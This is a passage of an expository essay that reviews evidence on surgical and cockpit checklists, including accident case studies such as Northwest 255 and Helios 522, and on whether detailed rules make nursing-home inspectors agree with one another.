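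Researchers, like managers, have often not examined how teams complete the checklist. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) reviewed 300 studies, and only 38% of them described in any way how teams completed it. In those that did, the checklist was more clearly associated with communication and safety culture than with complications or deaths.

### Did Ontario fail to use the list properly?

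The patient-safety expert Lucian Leape and other supporters of the checklist argued that Ontario had not really tested it, because hospitals had exaggerated their compliance and staff had adopted it grudgingly under a government mandate. Leape stressed that the checklist depends on people's behavior and the culture of the operating room, not just on ticking boxes.

The video studies make this answer plausible. If teams at leading hospitals discuss only about a quarter of the prompts, Ontario's figure of 99% is almost no evidence that teams there carried out the list properly. The answer is weaker on training and reluctance. Ontario did not require formal team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals reported using an educational program or some other special effort to introduce the list. To test whether reluctance was to blame, Urbach and colleagues assumed that hospitals that adopted the list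 early were keener on it, and found that they gained no more than late adopters. Early adoption is a rough measure of enthusiasm, but the result counts slightly against the critics.

Several studies report better outcomes when teams complete the whole checklist. *Surgical Checklist Implementation Project*, by Mayer, Sevdalis, Rout and colleagues, reports that in five British hospitals the odds of a complication were more than 40% lower when teams did so. They completed it in only 62% of operations, and completing it did not seem to help low-risk patients.

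These comparisons have the same weakness as the Norwegian exclusions, and results from a Dutch hospital show how severe it can be. Compared with patients treated before the checklist was introduced, patients had 77% lower odds of death if their teams completed it and 57% higher odds if their teams did not use it at all. Introducing a checklist can hardly have harmed patients whose teams never used it, so staff must have skipped it mostly for the sickest patients, such as those who needed surgery at once. Urbach and colleagues, who describe this study, think such selection explains much of the apparent harm. It would also exaggerate the benefit of completing the checklist.

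A better approach is to improve how teams use the list and see what changes. *Transforming team performance through reimplementation of the surgical safety checklist*, by the surgeon James Etheridge and his colleagues, describes such an effort at two large academic hospitals in Singapore, where staff already used a list in nearly every operation. The researchers redesigned and reintroduced it with more attention to how people learn and work. Physician's Weekly gives the results for 161 operations before the change and 91 after. Every measure of how faithfully teams carried out the checklist improved. The average score on a standard teamwork scale rose from 37.1 to 42.4, and interruptions caused by equipment fell by an estimated 87%, although the true fall could be as small as 22%.

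Deaths and serious complications also seemed to fall, but Etheridge and colleagues treated that analysis as exploratory. The study shows that hospitals can improve how teams use a checklist that everyone already ticks. It is much weaker evidence that patients benefit, because it compared the same hospitals before and after and was far too small to detect a change in deaths.

After several adverse events, Singapore General Hospital investigated how staff used its surgical checklist and found them just ticking boxes, often without knowing what the list was for. The hospital reworked the list and reports on the website HealthXchange that adverse events fell to zero. But adverse events usually fall in the year after a run of bad luck, whatever the hospital does, so the new list may not explain the drop.

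OR Manager, a trade publication, reports on a study of 591 operations that measured fidelity separately from adherence. About 19% of the operations had a delay during surgery, mostly because equipment was missing or broken. Adherence was about the same in operations with and without delays (96.3% and 95.6%), but fidelity was lower in those with delays (77.1% versus 80.5%). Defenders of the checklist would predict this pattern, since a team that really discusses its equipment before cutting should notice if something is missing. However, the difference in fidelity is only about three percentage points, and a well-organized team would probably have both better discussions and better-stocked rooms.

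Larger-scale evidence comes from South Carolina, where Berry, Edmondson and colleagues offered a twelve-part program to every hospital performing surgery. *Structured implementation of surgical safety checklists to facilitate teamwork and behavior change* describes the program. Results published in 2017 showed that deaths after surgery fell from 3.4% to 2.8% in the 14 hospitals that completed it, while there was no such fall in the other hospitals. Participation was voluntary, and managers with the energy to finish the program were probably improving other things too, so the comparison probably overstates the checklist's effect.

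### A defense that could survive any result

The defense that teams used the checklist badly may well be right about Ontario, but people can use it to dismiss any disappointing study. Supporters credit the checklist when patients do better after a hospital adopts it, but blame poor use when patients do no better. Almost no team uses the checklist perfectly, so supporters can nearly always find omissions to point to. In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach and colleagues complain that few of their critics considered that the checklist might be less effective than the early studies suggested.

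The critics also judged the studies by different standards. In the eight-hospital study, teams completed all six tracked safety steps for only 57% of patients after the hospitals introduced the checklist. In the hospital with the largest improvement, they did not complete all six for any patient. Yet nobody dismissed that study because teams skipped steps. If incomplete use is enough to explain why deaths did not clearly fall in Ontario, it is unclear why they fell by nearly half in hospitals that also skipped steps.

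A reasonable explanation is that the eight hospitals, or at least the poorer ones, started from such a low level that even partial use of the checklist added important steps, such as timely antibiotics, whereas Ontario's hospitals had already made the easy gains, and only full and attentive use could have added much. If this is right, more faithful use should improve outcomes in wealthy hospitals, with the largest gains where staff most often omit steps that are known to work.

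BetterBirth is the closest thing to a fair test of such a prediction, although it concerned childbirth in a poor region. The researchers measured what attendants did, chose the facilities at random and counted the results for all of them, so they could not blame poor results on box-ticking or leave out awkward cases. Attendants carried out far more of the listed practices, but mothers and babies fared no better. Defenders can still say that 73% adherence was too low or that coaching should have continued, but these replies are weak unless defenders say in advance what level would be enough.

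A smaller British study also gave evidence against the defense. According to de Jager and colleagues, it combined a day of teamwork training with six weeks of coaching. Complications rose from 21.5% to 26.8% in the trained group and fell slightly in a comparison group. The study was too small to adjust for differences between the patients, so it does not prove that training does harm. But a small study in which complications fell after training would probably have attracted more attention.

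Frequent changes to the list make the defense harder to test, because supporters can say that an unfavorable study tested the wrong version. The WHO encourages hospitals to adapt the list. Norway's version had 20 items and Copenhagen's had 28, while the form in Split also included spaces for signatures and the times of each stage. Turley, Elam and Brindle (2023), in *International perspectives on modifications to the surgical safety checklist*, interviewed surgical staff in high-income countries, who favored reviewing their lists routinely. That is sensible, because a team is more likely to take a list seriously if it suits the operation.

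Researchers now have the tools for a better test. Patient Safety Solutions' *Is Your Surgical Safety Checklist Working?* (2024) describes CheckPOINT, a form on which an observer rates a team from 1 to 7 on adherence, communication, attitude and engagement. Video can provide similar information for thousands of operations. Few hospitals would agree to give up the checklist, so a trial could let them all keep their present lists and give them retraining like Singapore's, in an order set at random as it was for the Norwegian specialties.

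The researchers would need to decide beforehand how much fidelity should improve and which complications should become rarer as a result. Complications are a better target than deaths, which are so rare in wealthy hospitals that only an enormous trial could detect a change. The researchers would also have to count every operation, including emergencies in which the team skipped the checklist. If fidelity reached the level supporters had named and patients did no better, supporters could no longer blame the result on poor use of the checklist, at least in hospitals like those.

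## Do cockpit checklists catch errors?

Medicine took the checklist from aviation, where the usual origin story begins on October 30, 1935. The US Army Air Corps was testing a new four-engine Boeing bomber, the Model 299, at Wright Field in Ohio. The aircraft took off, climbed steeply, stalled and crashed. The crash killed the pilot, Major Ployer Hill, and Boeing's test pilot, Leslie Tower. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash* (1935), the rudder and elevator were still locked, so nobody could have controlled the aircraft, and a board of officers found no structural or engine failure.

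The locks kept wind from moving these surfaces while the aircraft was parked. Donald Putt, the co-pilot, survived, and the Air Force Historical Foundation's *30 Oct 1935* reports his recollection that neither he nor Hill had released them. He said earlier aircraft used a piece of wood with a red streamer attached. The Model 299 had internal pins that a pilot pulled out by stepping on a release. A red streamer is hard to overlook, so Boeing's switch to internal pins probably removed a useful reminder.

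The Army canceled an order for 65 of the bombers but kept testing the design, which became the B-17. Its pilots received short written lists for takeoff, flight, and before and after landing. Degani and Wiener cite US Air Service checklists from 1920, so Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* goes too far in crediting the crash with bringing the checklist into existence. Gawande writes that pilots then flew the Model 299 for 1.8 million miles without an accident. But a single crash is little evidence of how often pilots would have crashed without the list, and pilots who knew how Hill died were unlikely to forget the locks anyway.

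### Three ways to run a checklist

In Read-Do mode, one pilot reads out each item and the other sets the control. If an interruption makes them skip an item, they may never notice, because nobody checks the controls afterward.

In challenge and response, one pilot reads out an item and the other looks at the control and states its condition. For example, the answer to "landing gear" is "down, three green", meaning three green lights show the wheels are locked in place.

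Most airlines combine challenge and response with Do-Confirm. The pilots set everything from memory, moving across the panels in a fixed order called a flow, and then verify only the most important items. Read-Do is more common in emergencies, which are too rare for pilots to know every step by heart.

Pilots who set items from memory and then verify them against the checklist have two chances to get each one right. Suppose they set a switch wrongly on one flight in 100, and the check misses one wrong switch in 100. If these failures are independent, the switch stays wrong on one flight in 10,000. But if pilots who set the switch wrongly because they were hurrying also rush the check, the rate could be much closer to one in 100.

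### Degani and Wiener's field study

Degani and Wiener rode in the cockpit on 72 flights with 42 crews at one American airline, without telling the crews what they were studying. They also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines and read accident and incident reports. They did not count errors, so their study is better evidence of how pilots misuse checklists than of how often they do so.

At night, some crews took out the checklist card but left the light off and recited the items from memory. Others touched the card without picking it up. Pilots often responded to an item immediately, before looking at the control, while the colleague reading the list kept his eyes on the card. Some read out several items at once and got several answers back. Two of six Boeing 757 crews skipped all the in-flight checklists on a short last flight of the day. In both cases, the captain was responsible for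 reading the lists, and the co-pilot said nothing.

Degani and Wiener thought bad design encouraged some of this. A paper card does not show where the crew stopped, and a pilot can say "set" or "checked" without reading an instrument. One airline's DC-9 list had 81 items to complete by takeoff, and crews on short routes flew as many as ten flights a day. For the same model of Boeing 757, one airline had 50 items before takeoff and another had 13. Managers sometimes added an item to everyone's list because one pilot had made a mistake.

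Their report ends with 16 guidelines. Among other things, they wanted airlines to:

- put the most critical items first, before anything can interrupt the crew
- have pilots state the actual setting instead of "checked"
- have pilots touch the control as they check it
- finish each list with a spoken announcement that it is complete
- complete the taxi list near the gate, well away from active runways
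- check the flaps again before takeoff if a change of runway might alter the setting

Some of Degani and Wiener's guidelines conflict. They also wanted items to follow the layout of the panels, which may leave a critical item near the end, and in that case they would usually move it up. They found no simple answer to how long a list should be, since pilots may skip a long list, while a short one may omit the control that is set wrong.

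### A checklist nobody called for

Northwest Airlines Flight 255 crashed just after takeoff from Detroit on August 16, 1987, killing 154 people on board and two on the ground. The pilots had not extended the flaps and slats, the surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the crew had failed to use the taxi checklist, which included a check of both.

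Northwest required the captain to call for each list, and the first officer to ask about it if the captain did not. This captain did not call for the taxi list, and the first officer did not ask about it. Just as the aircraft left the gate, a controller assigned a different runway, and the first officer had to collect new weather information and recalculate the takeoff figures. Other Northwest pilots testified that they normally finished the taxi list within a minute or two of moving. By the time this crew had dealt with the interruptions, the aircraft had left the part of the airport where they would usually have remembered the list.

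An automatic warning should have sounded when the captain began the takeoff, but the warning system had no electrical power. The NTSB traced the power loss to a circuit breaker but could find no fault in it.

Dean and Pruchnicki (2008) compare the crash with a regional jet's departure from another Midwestern airport in January 2008. The jet's captain called for the taxi checklist, interrupted the first officer to query a taxi instruction, and never returned to the list. The first officer later ran the last checklist before takeoff and thought he saw a message confirming that the aircraft was ready, but there was no such message. This time the warning sounded, and the captain abandoned the takeoff at about 30 knots. The alarm caught an error that both pilots had missed despite two checklists, probably because it did not depend on anyone's attention.

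### A checklist answered wrongly

On August 14, 2005, the pilots of Helios Airways Flight 522 ran their checklists but did not notice that the cabin-pressure system was in manual mode. Maintenance staff had apparently left it there. The crew should have returned it to automatic while preparing the Boeing 737 to leave Cyprus, but they missed the setting then and again on both the before-start and after-takeoff checklists.

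As the air thinned, a horn sounded to warn of low cabin pressure. The 737 uses the same horn to warn that an aircraft is not ready for takeoff, and the pilots apparently mistook it for the takeoff warning. They kept climbing until they passed out. The autopilot kept the aircraft flying for about three hours, until it ran out of fuel and crashed in Greece, killing all 121 people aboard.

In *Designing a Better Error Trap*, Berman and Dismukes (2010) imagine how a pilot could answer such a checklist in good faith. Asked about pressurization, he glances at the dial for the landing altitude, sees nothing unusual and says "set". After takeoff he remembers that a gauge had moved off zero and says "checked". Neither answer required him to look at the switch that was wrong.

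Other accidents suggest these were not isolated events. Flight Safety Digest's *Studies Suggest Methods for Optimizing Checklist Design and Crew Performance* (1995) cites a study of 37 major American accidents involving flight crews between 1978 and 1990. Eight happened at takeoff, and in six of those the crew had made checklist errors while taxiing. But as Dekker objected, accident counts leave out flights that end safely, so observing ordinary flights gives better evidence.

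### Sixty flights from the jumpseat

Benjamin Berman, an airline pilot and researcher, observed 60 flights at three airlines in two countries from the spare cockpit seat. He studied each airline's manual beforehand and noted every deviation from it, however small. He and Key Dismukes, a NASA psychologist, called these deviations rather than errors because some were sensible. For instance, a pilot might make a required callout late because a controller was talking.

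In *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, Dismukes and Berman (2010) report 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight. Of these, 194 were in checklist use, 391 in monitoring the aircraft and each other, and 314 in the main work of flying, such as setting up systems and talking to controllers. Every flight had at least one deviation, and one had 38.

Somebody caught 161 of the 899, or 18%. The two pilots caught 129 of the 161, air traffic controllers caught 17, and Berman caught 11. On one flight, he spoke up because the first officer had transposed two digits of the takeoff heading and the captain, busy steering onto the runway, had not checked it.

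Only 14% of the checklist deviations were caught, and the rate depended heavily on the type:

| Checklist deviation | Seen | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Used the list to set controls, instead of setting them first and then verifying | 48 | 1 |
| Answered without looking properly | 43 | 7 |
| Omitted an item, or did it incompletely or incorrectly | 42 | 6 |
| Started the list at a bad time | 31 | 4 |
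| Ran the list from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Did not call for the list | 13 | 10 |

Pilots were good at noticing that a colleague had forgotten a whole checklist, the lapse that led to the crash of Northwest 255, but they rarely corrected a colleague who ran one badly. Because a careless check sounds much like a careful one, it is harder to notice than the silence left by a forgotten checklist.

These figures make cockpits look worse than they are. One airline's lists contained 197 challenges and responses per flight, and crews made an average of 3.2 checklist deviations. That is a deviation rate of about 1.6% if each challenge or response can go wrong in only one way. Each can go wrong in several ways, so Dismukes and Berman put the rate well under 1%. They also traced the consequences of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights. Of these, 44 put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as the wrong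 speed or an incorrect system setting, and most of the rest had no visible effect.

A low catch rate for deviations also does not imply a low catch rate for dangerous errors. The figure closest to what an airline would want to know is that somebody caught 32 of the 62 systems that pilots had set incorrectly. Dismukes and Berman do not say how many of the 32 were caught through a checklist. They describe one clear success, in which a checklist item about navigation radios revealed that the captain had not tuned his. They also describe an error nearly the same as the Helios one. A first officer forgot to put a 737's pressurization system in flight mode, and the crew missed it on two checklists that both covered the panel.

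Captains caught 27.9% of deviations when the first officer was flying, while first officers caught 12.1% when the captain was flying. Berman could not tell whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or kept quiet more often. In earlier simulator studies, first officers tended to hint at a problem where captains gave an order, which at least partly supports the idea that they kept quiet more often. Captains and first officers both said they most often stayed silent because the error seemed minor.

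The study has several weaknesses. Each flight had only one observer, so nobody could test whether a second would have recorded the same things. Berman judged where pilots were looking by the direction of their heads. He also found more checklist deviations in the aircraft he knew best. The crews knew he was there, which probably made them more careful. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, though these weaknesses don't make it likely that crews catch most checklist deviations.

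### How a practiced check stops being a look

Pilots can look straight at a control and see what they expect. On one of Berman's flights, a captain looked at a switch that was off and said "on". On another, a captain said the doors were closed while looking down at his flight bag. A light on the overhead panel showed an open cargo door, and his first officer caught the error.

In 1988, the crew of Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 went through a checklist but did not notice that the flaps were not extended. Their Boeing 727 crashed after taking off from Dallas-Fort Worth, and 14 people died. The cockpit recording contains the challenge "flaps" and the correct reply, "fifteen, fifteen, green light". Degani and Wiener point out that the reply came in less than a second, which left hardly any time to check the flaps.

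Experience makes this error more likely, because the controls are nearly always set correctly. If a switch is wrong on one flight in 1,000, a pilot who never looks at it still gives the correct answer on the other 999, and he gets no sign that he has stopped checking. He may also mistake a memory of setting the switch on a different flight that morning for a memory of setting it on this one.

In the most common checklist deviation, pilots lost the protection of a second check because they skipped all or part of the flow and set the controls as they read the list. Berman and Dismukes think that many people find it hard to check something carefully twice within a few minutes, and that doing so can feel like a waste of time. At one airline, the list repeated almost every item in the flow, which made the shortcut more tempting. Pilots who take it also miss anything that is in the flow but not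 on the list, such as a scan of the instruments for failure warnings.

Some checklist items combine two checks under one prompt. At one airline, the response to "hydraulics" was "set and checked", which covered both the pump switches on the overhead panel and the pressure gauges on the front panel. Some pilots looked only at the switches. They probably didn't realize they had missed the gauges, because they had checked something and given the right response.

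A badly timed checklist can be useless or even dangerous. One captain called for the taxi checklist as the aircraft approached a runway intersection, so the first officer was looking down at the card when both pilots should have been looking outside.

Calling for a checklist too early can also lead pilots to stop partway through it. In 1983, both engines of a Republic Airlines DC-9 stopped at 35,000 feet because the main tanks were empty, although the center tank held plenty of fuel. During takeoff, a knob had come off the autopilot panel, and the distracted captain called for the climb checklist too early. The first officer started it, planned to pause before the hydraulic pump item, and then had to retract the flaps and change radio frequency. He thought afterward that he had probably left the center-tank pumps off. The engines restarted at about 12,000 feet, and the crew landed safely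 in Las Vegas.

### Pointing, touching and naming the value

Most of the proposed remedies force the checker to look. Berman watched a first officer point to each switch on the overhead panel as he named it, which also drew the captain's attention to the switch and slowed them both down a little. Dean and Pruchnicki recommend saying what the flap setting should be, looking at the indicator and touching the handle. Naming a value has a similar effect, because a pilot who must say "altimeters 30.10" has to find the number first.

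Berman and Dismukes did not test whether pointing catches more errors. Pointing very likely helps at first, but it could also become automatic. Degani and Wiener described pilots who touched the card, then recited the list from memory without really checking. An airline that adopts pointing should therefore occasionally set switches incorrectly in its simulators to see whether pilots still catch the errors.

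Another remedy is to split the "hydraulics" item into one for the switches and another for the gauges, though every split makes the list longer. An airline can also have pilots restart the checklist after an interruption, which is practical only if the list is short.

The evidence is better for marking each item as the crew completes it. A handbook for nuclear power plants estimates that workers make an error on one item in 100 when the list has no way to mark items off, and on three in 1,000 when it has one. Two experiments around 1980 compared paper lists with computer displays that kept track of completed items. In both, people made fewer errors with the computer, but in one they also took longer. Many modern airliners have electronic checklists that can sense whether some controls are set correctly. Only one of Berman's 60 flights had an electronic list, so he could not compare electronic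 lists with paper ones.

Getting first officers to speak up is harder. Dismukes and Berman praise captains who say before the flight that they expect to make mistakes and want to hear about them. Saying this takes little effort and makes a correction less embarrassing for both pilots. Dismukes and Berman also want airlines to teach first officers how to challenge a captain, because just telling them to do it has not worked well.

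### When the emergency outran the list

On January 15, 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport, and both engines lost nearly all their thrust. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, took the controls and started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, without waiting to reach that step in the checklist. The first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, began the three-page checklist for the loss of both engines. Airbus had written it for a failure at cruising altitude, where a crew would have far more time.

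The aircraft came down in the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the bird strike. Skiles spent that time trying to restart the engines and did not get far beyond the first page of the checklist. The crew never reached the items for landing on water, which included a button to close openings in the hull. Missing that step made little difference because the impact tore larger holes. Starting the generator early mattered more, since it kept the flight controls powered. All 155 people survived. The NTSB later called for a checklist designed for losing both engines at low altitude.

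The crew of Qantas Flight 32 had more time but far more to check. On November 4, 2010, an engine on their Airbus A380 burst a few minutes after takeoff from Singapore, and fragments cut through wiring, fuel lines and hydraulics. The aircraft's computer displayed dozens of faults, each with its own procedure. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, first leveled off, and the crew decided they could safely stay in the air near the airport while they worked out what was wrong. The five pilots who happened to be in the cockpit took about 50 minutes to get through the procedures.

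The crew followed most of the procedures but refused to transfer fuel between tanks because they did not trust the damaged fuel system. The transfer procedure was designed for intact pipes and pumps, and the computer could not detect that they were damaged. De Crespigny later said that he stopped trying to keep track of everything that had failed and instead asked what still worked. The aircraft landed safely, with 469 people on board, almost two hours after takeoff.

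Both crews used the procedure much as Dekker recommends, as a resource to apply with judgment. Skiles kept reading his checklist until he ran out of time, and the Qantas crew worked through nearly all of theirs. They departed from the list when they could give a specific reason, either that an item was urgent or that it relied on equipment that was probably broken. Both flights are famous partly because they ended well. A crew that skipped a vital step for an equally plausible reason, and crashed, would appear in the accident statistics as a checklist failure.

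### Nobody has tested flying without a checklist

No trial has compared airline flights with and without checklists. American regulations require every airline to have an approved checking procedure and crews to follow it, so an airline could not legally run such a trial. Airline accidents have become much rarer since 1935, but engines, navigation, weather forecasting, training and automatic warnings all improved over the same period, and nobody can say how much of the decline is due to checklists. Surgery, which borrowed the idea from aviation, now has better evidence on whether checklists catch errors.

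Researchers could run such a trial in a simulator. After the pilots had finished their flow, the researchers would set a few controls wrongly, such as the pressurization switch. One group of crews would then run the usual checklist, and another would spend the same few minutes looking over the cockpit however they liked. A third group could run the checklist while pointing at each item. The pilots should not know that the study is about checklists, and some of the faults should be on controls that the checklist omits, to test whether running it makes pilots less likely to notice other errors.

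## Do detailed rules make inspectors agree?

Government inspectors can close a restaurant or cut off a nursing home's funding, so owners complain when one inspector fails what another has passed. Regulators usually respond by writing more specific rules, on the theory that inspectors will disagree less if they know exactly what to look for.

John and Valerie Braithwaite, two Australian social scientists, came to doubt this theory while studying nursing homes. In *The Politics of Legalism* (1995), they define a rule as a legal norm that requires or forbids a particular action in particular circumstances. A standard tells people to pursue a goal or value without saying how. "Serve hot meals at 60 degrees or above" would be a rule, and "residents enjoy their food" would be a standard. They argue that making each part of a law more precise can make inspectors less consistent in applying the whole,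 which they call the reliability paradox.

### Thirty-one standards in Australia

In 1987, after a series of scandals, Australia adopted 31 standards for nursing homes. Governments, the industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated wording broad enough for all of them to accept. One standard required staff to respect residents' dignity, and another required a homelike environment. Critics called them "motherhood statements". The Braithwaites agreed at the time and were embarrassed to describe the standards to American regulators.

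They then tested the standards in 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria. An official team of two or three inspectors spent an average of 6.5 hours in each home. A senior nurse inspected the home at the same time, without discussing the standards with the team. The team and the nurse each rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". Afterward they compared their ratings, argued about the differences and could change them.

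The reliability of the total score was 0.93 before the two sides conferred and 0.96 afterward. The first figure is better evidence of agreement, because the second includes cases where one side persuaded the other. The two sides independently gave the same rating for homelike environment in 88% of homes, even though nobody had expected inspectors to rate it consistently.

A high pass rate, which would make raters often agree by chance, does not explain these results. On 12 of the 31 standards, fewer than half of the ratings were "met", and the two sides agreed about failures as readily as about passes. The nurses had also favored homes with problems in their selection, to give themselves more chances to disagree.

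The evidence on validity is weaker. The researchers asked 410 directors of nursing to rate their own homes, and their total scores correlated with the inspectors' at 0.88. But inspectors had visited shortly before, so some directors may have been repeating what they had just heard. The full report, *The Reliability and Validity of Nursing Home Services* (Braithwaite, Braithwaite and colleagues, 1991), describes its tests of validity as limited and raises doubts about some of the standards.

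### Hundreds of rules in the United States

American nursing homes had over 500 federal requirements by 1986. A reform that year cut the number to 357, but a 1987 law added many more, and states had their own. Most American inspectors were checking compliance with over a thousand regulations. Braithwaite and Braithwaite collected three studies in which two teams had inspected the same homes:

| Place | Homes | Time between visits | Overlap in the faults cited |
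|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | About 30 days | 8% of faults cited by either team |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | 25% of regulations cited by the official team |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | 58% of faults cited by either team |

The Tennessee figure looks better than Wisconsin's mainly because the measure is more generous. The second Tennessee team found twice as many faults as the first. If the first team cited 100 and the second 200, with 25 in common, the teams cited 275 different faults and agreed on only 9% of them. New York and Massachusetts would score 84% by the Tennessee measure, because the independent teams found 84% of what the state teams found.

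In both Wisconsin and Tennessee, the second team found more faults than the first, even though homes usually fix things after failing an inspection. Changes between visits might explain some of the disagreement, but a federal memorandum on the Wisconsin visits concluded that most of the faults the second team found had existed during the first visit. Still, the study with simultaneous visits, which most resembles the Australian study, produced by far the best American result, though it covered only 13 homes.

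Some evidence from Wisconsin also suggests that American inspectors were not simply worse at the job. Researchers there wrote a measure of care with just 11 criteria and sent five two-person teams to nine homes. The scores had a reliability of 0.78. In a later sample of 65 homes, scores on this measure were almost uncorrelated (0.12) with the number of faults that government inspectors cited.

### How more rules can mean more discretion

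The Braithwaites watched 44 American inspections and 59 Australian ones to find out why the results differed. In their account, rules multiply after a home fails a broad standard that a similar home has passed. The industry demands a tighter definition, and consumer groups support the change because they think vague standards are hard to enforce. Legislators then split the standard in two, and later split each half again.

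When there are too many rules to keep in mind, inspectors rely on the few they know. One inspector in the Midwest said she and her colleagues used about 10% of the state's regulations repeatedly and most of them never. Which rules inspectors use depends partly on their profession, since a pharmacist tends to find problems with drugs and a lawyer problems with patients' rights.

At the end of a visit, the team discusses the problems it has noticed and cites a rule for each. The team leader then ticks all the other rules as "met", without reading them or asking whether anyone has checked them. One team passed a home on every dietary rule because its dietary problems looked too serious to investigate before the deadline. Two weeks later, a dietician failed the home on many of those rules.

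The inspectors also decided that a problem deserved a citation before they looked for a rule against it. They recognized bad infection control from their training, for example, and then searched for a regulation that covered it. They might find one, three, or none that really fit. Their choice of rule affected the penalty, because citing a rule that the home had broken the year before created a repeat violation, whereas citing a minor rule had almost no consequences. Inspectors said they based the choice partly on how bad the home was overall and how hard its staff had been trying. Legislators had written detailed rules to limit this kind of discretion, but the rules increased it.

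Australian inspection teams could discuss all 31 standards one by one. They listed the positive and negative evidence on each, and collected more if they had too little. They then had to explain every rating to the home's managers, so they could not easily pass a standard they had forgotten to check.

This account is persuasive about what inspectors do, but the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from the number of rules. The Braithwaites credit four other features of the Australian system: it had no detailed protocols, accepted subjective judgments, relied heavily on residents' views, and did not use random samples. Nearly all Australian directors of nursing had also taken a course on the standards. A country could require inspectors to discuss every item without making the items vague, as long as the list was short.

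### Agreeing on the total but not on the fault

The two countries' figures also measure different things. The Australian figure of 0.93 describes agreement on the number of faults, while the American percentages describe how often teams cite the same faults. Two teams could agree perfectly on the totals without any overlap if each cited two faults in one home, five in a second and nine in a third, but never the same fault.

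*Reliability of the Nursing Home Survey Process* (Lee, Gajewski and Thompson, 2006), a later American study, reports both kinds of agreement for pairs of Kansas teams, one local and one from another region, that inspected homes together. The reliability of the total number of faults was 0.87, not far below the Australian figure. For serious faults it was 0.76. But the teams often disagreed about which regulation a home had broken and how severe or widespread the problem was.

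The Kansas teams had an easier task in one respect, because they saw the same things at the same time, while the Australian nurse had to gather her own evidence. Even so, the result suggests that much of the apparent gap between the countries comes from the choice of measure, since American inspectors with hundreds of rules could agree fairly well on how many problems a home had.

The Braithwaites anticipated part of this objection. With 500 rules there are 499 ways to cite the wrong one, so low overlap could be a statistical artifact. They reply that this doesn't help an owner who has been treated inconsistently, and that a system with so many chances for error is badly designed. That is a good answer for an owner whose penalty depends on the rule cited, but it matters much less to a family choosing a home, which mostly wants to know whether the care is good.

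Inspectors can also disagree when they have only a few labels to choose from. English hospital inspectors place their findings in five domains (safety, effectiveness, caring, responsiveness and leadership) and rate services on a four-point scale from inadequate to outstanding. Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016), in *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, asked 286 inspectors to classify and rate ten short descriptions of hospital services. On an index that corrects for chance agreement, individuals scored about 0.79 for the rating but only 0.34 for the domain. Simulated groups of five, deciding by majority vote, reached 0.85 for the rating and 0.55 for the domain.

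Some of this gap arises because the index treats neighboring ratings as a small disagreement, while any mismatch between domains counts as a full one. But inspectors also complained that the domains overlapped. If a hospital has no interpreters, for example, care becomes less safe, less effective and less responsive. A short list of broad categories therefore does not guarantee agreement, because inspectors still have to decide where each problem belongs.

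### Reliable inspections that miss things

Inspectors can also agree because none of them looks closely. One Australian standard said that nursing homes should help residents keep control of their money. Inspectors asked a staff member how the home managed residents' accounts, looked at some documents and asked residents whether they had any problems. Inspectors who did this reached the same rating. A team that audited the accounts might have discovered theft, and the Braithwaites acknowledge that its more accurate rating would have reduced agreement between inspectors.

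American inspectors did examine some things more thoroughly. They had to observe staff giving out medicines and count the mistakes, and they often found error rates of 10% or more. Australian inspectors consistently missed such problems. Even Braithwaite and Braithwaite, the leading critics of detailed rules, wanted Australia to copy some of the American procedures, including the systematic observation of treatments.

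A bad protocol can hide problems. When New York State tested a new inspection system, it told inspectors to assess the treatment of pressure ulcers from patients' charts. One inspector watched a patient receive care instead, and saw that the care was inadequate and the ulcer was getting worse. The evaluators concluded that she and the other inspector disagreed because she had done more than the protocol required. If she had read only the chart, the two inspectors would probably have agreed, and both would have been wrong. The medication procedure worked better because it required inspectors to observe the care itself.

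Research from the Netherlands suggests that a structured method makes inspectors more consistent in what they examine than in how they judge it. Pot, Kok and colleagues (2023), in *Regulation of long-term care for older persons*, describe a comparison of a loosely structured method for inspecting Dutch hospitals with a highly structured one for nursing homes. Hospital inspectors chose which topics to discuss and sometimes left out possible risks. Nursing-home inspectors covered the same criteria everywhere, but their reasons for a verdict did not always match the official standard.

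Inspectors can also share a bias. Tuijn found in *The quality of regulatory judgments of health care inspectors* that Dutch inspectors differed from one another and also tended to be more lenient than their inspectorate's standards required. Training them to agree could have left that leniency in place.

Experts disagree about whether inspectors should choose what to examine. Until October 1990, American inspectors had to examine a random sample of a nursing home's residents, and the Braithwaites repeatedly saw them cheat. Some inspectors added a resident who had complained of mistreatment, and others added one with several medical problems because that person could fill several quotas. One inspector described numbering residents 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 5 so that selecting every fifth resident would include the person he wanted.

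In *Fudging the nudge*, a 2012 study of restaurant grades, the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho agrees with the Braithwaites that inspectors need fewer and simpler criteria, but he suggests more random selection, such as measuring the temperature of three foods chosen by chance. Both positions make sense in their own settings. A thermometer reading takes seconds, and a random choice of foods gives a fair picture of a kitchen's usual condition. In a nursing home, drawing the sample could take one inspector most of a day, and a sample of 16 residents out of 80 will usually miss a single neglected resident. An inspector who notices signs of neglect should follow them.

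### Ritualism and the later Australian system

Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007), in *Regulating Aged Care*, later borrowed the sociologist Robert Merton's term "ritualism" to describe following the official procedure for reaching a goal while losing sight of the goal.

Their example is an American home where inspectors had previously ordered the staff to put goals into residents' care plans. The staff chose goals that were easy to meet. One resident was to smoke in her room on only three days a week, and another was to keep food out of her purse three days a week. This differs from box-ticking because the staff did write the goals the inspectors had asked for. Meanwhile, the home had rats, and staff had been giving residents their evening sleeping pills at eight in the morning. The inspectors thought the home should probably close, but a lawyer had recently given them a hard time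 in another case, and they took only weak action.

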